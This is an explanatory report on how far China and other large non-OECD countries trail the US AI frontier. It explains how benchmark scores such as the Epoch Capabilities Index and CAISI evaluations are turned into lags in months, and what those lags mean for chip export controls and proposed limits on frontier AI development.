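# How far large non-OECD countries lag the AI frontier, and what the lag means for limits on AI

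## What are the AI frontier and the next tier of national programmes?

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data. The best can write, translate, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Only a handful of companies can build models at that level. The AI frontier is the level of ability that the most capable models have reached at a given date, and a frontier developer is a company whose best model is among the world's most capable at that date.

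Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and Epoch AI set the scale by giving 150 points to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In late November 2026, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic both at about 174.

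Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, are the other three of the five developers listed in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing power the leading developers use. Meta's place is the least certain because an October 2026 comparison, International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, covered only the other four companies. Rankings of public models understate the leaders' capabilities because the companies hold back stronger models. Parekh notes that an unreleased OpenAI model already predicts text better than the company's public ones.

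The next tier behind these companies consists of the national AI programmes of large economies outside the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries). These programmes build or adapt large models but do not set the frontier. China is the closest follower. A follower's capability lag is the time since the frontier first reached the level of the follower's best current model. If the best Brazilian model of December 2026 did exactly as well as the best American model of December 2025, Brazil's lag would be twelve months.

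### Training a model and running it

Training produces a model, and running it afterwards is called inference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose advisory panel included nominees of China, India, Brazil and the Gulf states, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing power and a good deal of human labour.

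A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. A government can therefore use a model that no laboratory in its country could have trained. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost of running one depends on how many people use it and how hard their questions are.

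Running a model for its users also takes substantial computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to serve about a billion users, and the rest for research and training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer, need more computing power per question than older models did. A country with few chips could therefore give a strong model to its army or its tax office long before it could give one to every citizen.

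Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million units and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, about 615,000. These estimates have wide ranges, and Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that a company with 1 million units could carry out dozens of training runs at the same time, each on the scale of the one for GPT-4, the best model in the world in 2023.

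Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For frontier language models it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest run in Epoch AI's data, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that growth rate, a country that matched today's largest run but then stopped increasing its training compute would be behind by a factor of 25 in two years. But training compute is a weaker guide to ability than it used to be. Developers disclose little about their biggest runs, and Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models are run.

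Followers can build on the leaders' work. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt it. Chinese companies make some of the best open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led them on a cyber-skills index in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It cannot advance the frontier directly, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it can spread abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are secret. Diffusion is the broader term for the spread of methods, models and know-how from leaders to followers by any route, including published papers, hiring and theft.

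Many governments want a sovereign model, one that a national laboratory or company has built or adapted under national control. The developer may pre-train the model from scratch, or download a Chinese or American model and fine-tune it on local text. Fine-tuning costs far less but leaves the country dependent on someone else for the next version.

### The countries outside the OECD

Most of the large economies in question belong to BRICS, a diplomatic group of emerging powers. Its ten confirmed members are Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Russia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Together they account for about 40% of global GDP and more than half the world's population, according to The Indian Express' *Why Saudi Arabia engages with BRICS without formally joining it* (2026).

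Saudi Arabia was invited to join BRICS in 2023 but has never formally accepted, and its foreign minister attended the New Delhi summit in September 2026 as the representative of an invited country. Successive BRICS chairs have nevertheless listed it as a member. India, the 2026 chair, includes it in a Press Information Bureau list of eleven members, and commentators often use that count too. The Indian Express reports that Saudi Arabia is hesitating largely because it depends on American weapons and is still negotiating technology and nuclear agreements with the United States.

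Saudi Arabia is a large non-OECD economy whether or not it joins BRICS. So are Nigeria, Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia, which are among the ten states that are now BRICS partner countries, a looser status than membership.

The BRICS countries do not share one AI policy, and Vishnoi, in *Can BRICS write its own AI playbook, without the West?*, describes how widely their approaches differ. Brazil has moved towards a detailed, European-style AI law. China combines frontier-model development with licensing and content moderation, Russia puts security first, and India prefers light guidelines on top of existing law. The Gulf states, in this account, care less about writing rules than about buying computing power at scale.

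The OECD boundary has its own faults. The organisation has 38 members, and OECD's *Members and partners* names Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa as "Key Partners", non-members that take part in its daily work. The OECD is holding accession talks with eight countries, among them Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, and Indonesia hopes to join in 2028, according to Jawa Pos' *Prabowo Terima Sekjen OECD, Targetkan Indonesia Jadi Anggota Pertama dari ASEAN*. To join, Indonesia must reform its laws on matters such as foreign bribery, competition and statistics, which it could do without its AI models getting any better.

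OECD membership does not put a country at the frontier either. If every frontier model since 2023 is American, the other 37 members are followers too. The reason to draw the line at the OECD is mainly political. Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and most other close American allies with serious AI industries are members, and governments outside it generally have more cause to worry that the United States will cut off their supply of chips. This division fits some countries badly. India, for example, is outside the OECD but has its own technology arrangement with the United States, as Vishnoi points out.

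It is more useful to sort these countries by how much of the training their own laboratories do. China is in a group of its own. Its companies pre-train large models and publish many of them. On Epoch AI's index, they have trailed the American leaders by an average of seven months since 2023. In ordinary use the difference can be hard to notice. Stanford University's AI institute reported a March 2026 ranking in which users vote between two models' answers (Stanford HAI, 2026). Alibaba (1,449 points) and DeepSeek (1,424) shared the top tier with four American companies, led by Anthropic (1,503). The scores work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 54-point lead over Alibaba means that voters would pick its answer about 58% of the time.

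India, Russia and the UAE come next. Laboratories in all three have trained some large models from scratch, though well below frontier scale, and also adapt foreign models.

Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Vietnam and the rest mostly fine-tune foreign models, often open-weight ones, for local languages and uses, or rent access to models that run abroad. *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026), an opinion article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, argues that most countries will never build a frontier model and are instead in a race to use AI in places such as tax offices, customs posts and power grids. One reason is limited hardware. By the article's figures, the Global South excluding China and India hosts less than 3% of the world's high-performance computing capacity.

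The boundaries between these groups are blurry. A single ambitious training run would be enough to move Saudi Arabia or Brazil into a higher group. Training "from scratch" is also a matter of degree, since a laboratory can pre-train its own model partly on text that a foreign model generated.

### Supply controls and development limits

The size of these lags matters for two kinds of restriction on AI, which people easily confuse because both slow someone down.

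Supply controls deny other countries chips, chip-making tools or access to a leading country's models. The best-known example is the American export rules on advanced AI chips. Such controls directly affect only the followers, and they succeed on their own terms if they keep the lag long. Followers object to them. In September 2026 the BRICS leaders called for wider access to AI resources and for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem" (Rediff, *BRICS Summit Pushes For Safe And Inclusive AI Development*, 2026). A year earlier, in Rio de Janeiro, they had declared that access to AI must be fair and equitable for countries at every stage of development. Vishnoi, who is sympathetic, says that declaration gives little detail on how this would work, and suggests that the bloc's development bank could pay for shared computing capacity.

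Development limits are national or international rules that cap or slow the building of more capable AI. They would bind the leaders too, and would bind them first, because a cap set near the frontier would not affect anyone else for some time. One purpose is pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for pacing in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards, and international coordination on the rate of progress. Only the last of these is a development limit in the strict sense.

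Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, Elon Musk of xAI agreed with it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit the evaluators, according to International Business Times. Companies kept releasing new models and products in the following weeks. The article also includes the usual objection to such proposals, that an American pause might give a Chinese company the advantage. An agreement among several countries would face a related danger called breakout, in which one country secretly or openly advances past a limit that the others are observing. How serious either danger is depends a good deal on how far behind the lagging company or country starts.

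India shows why a government might want to escape supply controls but be ambivalent about development limits. Its public translation service, Bhashini, handles more than 300 million translations a month in 35 languages, according to The National. If an Indian laboratory wanted to train a large model on the language data behind Bhashini, a chip control that delayed or reduced the laboratory's order would slow India down and give it nothing in return.

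If the leading countries agreed to forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest known run, an Indian run of 10^25 FLOP would use a hundredth of the compute allowed. Even if Indian laboratories then expanded their runs fivefold every year, as the frontier has done, they would need almost three years to reach the limit. The Indian government might well welcome such a limit, because the leaders could not go beyond it while Indian laboratories caught up.

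India would also have reasons to fear the ceiling. It would hold back the American and Chinese models that Indian hospitals, ministries and software firms rent or download, delaying any benefits they might bring. The leaders would keep everything they had built before the rule took effect. And if the agreement allowed some laboratories to exceed the ceiling under licence, India would have to request a licence from the governments that were ahead when they wrote the rule.

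## How is a lag between AI models measured in months?

Measuring a capability lag in months requires a scale that covers both old and new models, and a record of when the frontier passed each point on it. A single test rarely covers a wide enough range, because today's best models get nearly full marks on tests from 2023, and models from 2023 fail most of any test hard enough to challenge today's best. Analysts therefore combine many tests, usually with a statistical method borrowed from school exams.

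### From test results to a single score

The method, item response theory, treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the record of which student solved what. The US government's testing body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the simplest version. In a May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) set it out as

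p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to find the abilities and difficulties that best reproduced those results.

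CAISI then converts ability into points, so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that succeeds 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) explains how CAISI converts scores into dates. A model counts as a frontier model if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI plots these models by release date and draws a straight line through each country's models, starting with o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart between the date the follower reached a score and the date the American frontier reached the same score.

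Giving each model a single number is a strong simplification. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level overall with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about level in cyber skills with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber skills. The statistical methods are also being used outside their usual conditions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools were built for human testing, whereas AI benchmarks have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may cluster.

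### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released one day earlier, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then about two and a half months old.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
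| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
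| **Overall score** | | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of success on a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4 Pro's (3^2.3). The July report gives the rule as a factor of 10 for every 400 points, which would make them 14 times as high. With odds 12 times as high, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 92% of the time on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 50% of the time, 57% where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, and 99% where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time. Whole benchmarks show smaller differences because they include tasks that are easy for both models or too hard for both.

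CAISI put the lag at about eight months because V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the frontier had gained roughly 54 points a month since then, so the margin of ±28 points on V4 Pro's score corresponds to only about two weeks either way.

The choice of tests matters far more. On the last six benchmarks in the table, V4 Pro is about as good as Opus 4.6 and never more than seven percentage points behind GPT-5.5. On the first three, which DeepSeek's technical report did not include, it trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. CAISI calculated that, on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro would be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

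CAISI's weighting increases the effect because it gives each of the five fields equal weight. ARC-AGI-2, the only test in its field, therefore counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together. Counting only these nine benchmarks, the three on which V4 Pro does badly carry half the total weight.

DeepSeek's own paper put V4 about three to six months behind the best models, not two, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. There is also no good evidence that Chinese companies overstate their models' performance more than American companies do. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of developer-reported and independent scores and found that the developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries.

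CAISI's choices have also drawn criticism. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the agency probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap it reports with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed about the same. CAISI partly answers this criticism in advance by noting that it committed to the benchmarks before it saw the results. This rules out picking tests because V4 Pro failed them, but it doesn't make the selection representative. CAISI also built PortBench and keeps it private, so outsiders cannot check whether it is a fair test.

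The disagreement over whether the gap is widening may come partly from the scales used to measure it. The Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, while CAISI's scale has no upper limit. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a ceiling like the index's compresses differences near the top.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

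Epoch AI's index, the ECI, applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* traces it to a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, who placed around 40 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50%. The slope is how sharply scores rise with ability, and so how well the benchmark separates models of similar strength. The fitting procedure chooses all these numbers together to predict the observed scores as closely as possible. As scaling01 explains, nobody has to set the weight of each benchmark by hand, and a model can get a score without having taken every test.

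In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150.0. GPT-5 was more than eight months old when V4 Pro came out, so the ECI roughly agrees with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag. A political motive at CAISI is therefore unlikely to explain that estimate, though the two measures share some benchmarks.

The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI gets this rate by fitting a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release. Dividing a gap in points by this rate gives a lag in time, but the result can differ from the lag Epoch AI publishes. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones, but dividing 8 points by the rate gives nearly seven months.

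Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats near-ties. For each day in the period, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To judge significance, it repeatedly resamples the benchmark results and refits the index each time. The open model counts as having caught up with an older frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these refits, even if the frontier model scores higher in all the others. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

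The last month probably reflects the uneven pace of the frontier, which barely moved between August and November 2025 and then gained more than 8 points by late April. In a fast period like the second one, the frontier gains 8 points in less time than the average rate implies.

The same scores give V4 Pro three different lags under these conventions. Counting from the release of GPT-5, V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind when it came out on 24 April 2026. The trend line passed V4 Pro's score in mid-July 2025, which makes the lag a little over nine months. Under the near-tie rule, V4 Pro would probably count as level with GPT-5 and the slightly better GPT-5 Pro. The first model clearly ahead of it would then be Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, making the lag only about five months. The near-tie figure is best read as the shortest lag the data allow, and the other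 two as central estimates.

The scores also change as new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points in the data used for the open-model analysis and 161.7 in September, a difference equal to two months of frontier progress. The method is therefore not precise enough to give a lag to the nearest month.

### Gaps in points, months and per cent

A gap in points and a lag in months can also move in different directions. Before reasoning models, the ECI frontier rose by about 6 points a year. A follower that stayed 7 points behind would have been fourteen months behind at that pace and six months behind at the present one. Its lag would have more than halved even though its models had come no closer in ability. The gap in points is therefore a better guide to how much worse a follower's model is, while the lag in months is a better guide to how soon the follower might reach the frontier's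 current level.

A capability lag measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The time a follower will need to reach today's frontier is a forecast, and it can be much longer. By extending trend lines, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would need eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026. In the same article, scaling01 also used trend lines to estimate that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a capability lag of about six months.

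Percentages are the least useful way to express the lag. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) states that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, and that the performance gap had "effectively closed". The 2.7% comes from scores on Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. The full chapter lists scores of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

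But Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave all its predictions unchanged, yet the same lead would shrink to 1.6% in percentage terms. The difference in points is meaningful, because every 400 points multiply the odds that voters prefer a model's answer by ten. With a 39-point lead, voters should prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That advantage is small, but it reflects which answer people like, and many of their questions are easy enough for both models to answer well.

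Comparisons over time often mix units. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from 17.5–31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but only the older numbers are differences in test accuracy. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) reported a gap of around 3% as the lowest on record, although Stanford HAI had already published a lower one. SPAR measured the gap in three ways in March 2026 and got results from 1.4% to 6.8%.

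Accuracy scores also distort comparisons, because the same difference means more near the top of a test. Going from 50% to 55% raises the odds of success by about a fifth, while going from 90% to 95% about doubles them. This affects LiveBench, which Stanford AIMS Lab lists among tests of knowledge and reasoning. To convert an average score on such a test into a lag, someone has to look up when the frontier first reached that score.

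Rankings are even harder to convert into months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in Arena's front-end coding test in July 2026. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index that month but ninth by September because other companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By scaling01's calculation, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index at release, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

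### What the public measures leave out

Public scores cover only models that outsiders can test. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one reason its estimate may understate the true gap.

Its other reason is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. In the extreme case, called contamination, the test questions end up in the training data, and a model can recall answers it could not have worked out. Stanford HAI also cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%. A nearly perfect score on a test with invalid questions may be a sign of memorising.

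A lag measured in months leaves out cost, which can favour the follower. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. CAISI found a smaller advantage when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A ministry with millions of routine documents to process might reasonably prefer a cheaper model that lags the frontier.

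Long tasks favour the leading models because small differences in reliability build up. If a model gets each step of a 32-step job right 98% of the time, it finishes the job without error about 52% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 19%. UK AISI measures lag by matching each open model to an older closed model with similar results. By this method, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. The institute treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and the results don't show whether a model lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going.

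Another approach is to measure the length of tasks by the time a human expert would need to complete them. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a follower seven months behind the leader could complete tasks only about a third as long with the same reliability.

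## How far behind is China?

In December 2026, the best public Chinese models are about six or seven months behind the best public American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven. The ChinaTalk figure relies on Epoch AI, which has found an average lag of seven months since 2023, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

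The table gives the lag in months for some leading Chinese models released since mid-2025.

| Release | Chinese model | Lag at release | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 3–4 months | Epoch AI's scores |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 7–8 months | Epoch AI's scores |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
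| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01, from a preliminary score |

The first two rows come from comparing scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Qwen3 (145.3 points) and V3.2 (144.6) fall between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025 (144.0) and OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 (146.8). Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek released new models between September and December 2025, but none scored noticeably higher than Qwen3 had in July, so the lag grew by about a month every month. The scores have margins of error of a few points, so the dates are approximate.

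### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025 and claimed to have trained it for just $6 million. Nvidia briefly lost 17% of its value and American markets lost $1 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

R1 was close to the frontier. In February 2025 it trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4% on Arena, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That gap is about six points, so voters would have preferred o1's answer about 51% of the time.

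The gap widened in April, when OpenAI released o3, which is 7.4 points ahead of R1 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's May update of R1 made up only about a third of that. The Arena gap also grew, from 0.4% to 2.7% by March 2026, although much of the press reported the 2.7% figure as evidence that China had caught up.

The next shock came in mid-July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), and the company calls it the largest open-weight model in the world. Axios declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. A week before the release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to truly reach the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Just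 like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

K3's most striking results were in front-end coding, building the parts of websites and apps that users see. Voters preferred its work about 76% of the time, against 58% for the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. It came ninth on general text and writing.

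People in the industry were impressed but mostly didn't think K3 had reached the frontier. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind called it "insanely good". Dean Ball of OpenAI found that in long coding sessions it matched the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which would put it roughly four to six months behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, saw a brittleness that suggested Moonshot had tuned the model to popular benchmarks. Ball and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, both work for competitors of Moonshot, but Moonshot itself acknowledged in its announcement that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

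### The 3% gap and the signs of widening

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the American lead at 3%, a record low on their measure. Their estimate was 10% to 15% over the year to spring 2026, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026).

The 3% gap comes from LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's. It ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. If five models fit within 2.3 points, the test probably does not separate the strongest ones very well. The fall from 15% to 3% is still evidence that Chinese models improved on this kind of question, but it does not show that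 they were nearly level with the frontier on harder work.

By late November, the news was about China falling behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points. In August the gap on the same index had been only 3 points, with Claude Opus 5 at 63 and both Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

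But Artificial Analysis had changed its method shortly before the November scores, so the 18-point gap on the new scale can't be compared with the three-point gap on the old one. If the scales were the same, Moonshot's newer model would be 13 points worse than its older one, which is hard to believe. The larger gap may mean that the new tests are harder and show differences that the old ones missed.

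*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, compares GLM-5.3 with closed American models such as Claude Opus 5.5. It may be another sign that the gap is widening, but it covers only cyber skills, and even there the lag has not clearly grown. In July, UK AISI had put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind on its own cyber tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

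Ahmed forecasts that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind if American companies manage to curb distillation. The best evidence for this forecast is that Chinese release schedules have started to slip. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but it may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to unnamed insiders cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, and Kimi K4 could be delayed until the middle of 2027.

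Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November, and says it matches models three or four times its size. If outside tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 will matter less.

### Why the same months look like convergence or divergence

GLM-5.2 is a good example of how much the choice of test matters, because many groups have tested it. It nearly matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview on exam questions but is far behind on long tasks and offensive cyber tasks. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Mythos Preview. On PortBench, the program-rewriting test, the scores were 42% and 80%. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known flaw in a web browser's code into a working attack, they were 21% and 57%.

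Results on coding tests vary just as much. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Exame reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 points against 85 for Opus 4.8 on tasks in a computer terminal, but 13 against 26 on longer programming work. ChinaTalk nevertheless considers China closest to the frontier in agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects code by itself. Chinese laboratories can check code by running it, which makes coding easier to train for than most skills.

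The measured lag may also depend on whether a developer could have prepared for the test. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times. GLM-5.2 was seven months behind on a private test of unusual machine-learning problems and a year behind on one of common-sense trick questions. Yet it beat GPT-5.5, then two months old, on an office-work exam that Artificial Analysis published only after GLM-5.2 came out. Tuning to known tests therefore can't explain all of its good results.

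The measured gap is also smaller just after a Chinese release than just after an American one. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each era, open models took half as long to match the era's first closed model as they had in the previous era.

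This is a sign of faster copying, though it rests on only three cases. It's also compatible with a steady lag, because the leaders keep improving after they release the first model of an era. A follower might match that first model in half the time it used to take and still be seven months behind the newest one.

Some of the disagreement is about things other than model capabilities. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans combine China's electricity supply, engineering talent and popular open models into one impression that it is catching up, even though the measured lag in general capability persists. Qian attributes much of this impression to the shock of R1.

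### Unreleased models

All these lags count from public release, so they understate the gap if the leaders hold back their best models for longer than the followers do. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this, which would make the true lag eight or nine months. This is one writer's estimate, but a plausible one. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for six weeks, and OpenAI took longer with o3, which Epoch AI lists as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. OpenAI had therefore presented a model stronger than R1 a month before R1 came out, although the version it eventually released may have been different.

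The correction should be the time American companies hold models back minus the time Chinese companies do. ChinaTalk reports evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out, and they have good reason to. Bloomberg Intelligence describes a brutal price war among more than 1,100 Chinese language models, and few companies in that position can afford to delay releasing their best product. Z.ai originally planned to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, which left little time to hold it back.

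Chinese developers do not always publish a model's weights right away. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk that people would use it for cyberattacks. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a paid service and kept its weights private. Neither decision changes the measured lag much, because outsiders could still test both models.

A change of policy in Beijing would matter more. Ball was surprised that the Chinese government allows the open release of models as strong as K3, and thinks the main reason is that it does not see AI as an existential threat. If the government changed its mind and told companies to keep their best models private, the public lag would grow even if the true lag stayed the same. Public scores would also leave out any model that a laboratory had built in secret for the state.

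### The breadth of the Chinese field

Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of companies in China build competitive models. Five of the Chinese companies appear most often in comparisons with the frontier.

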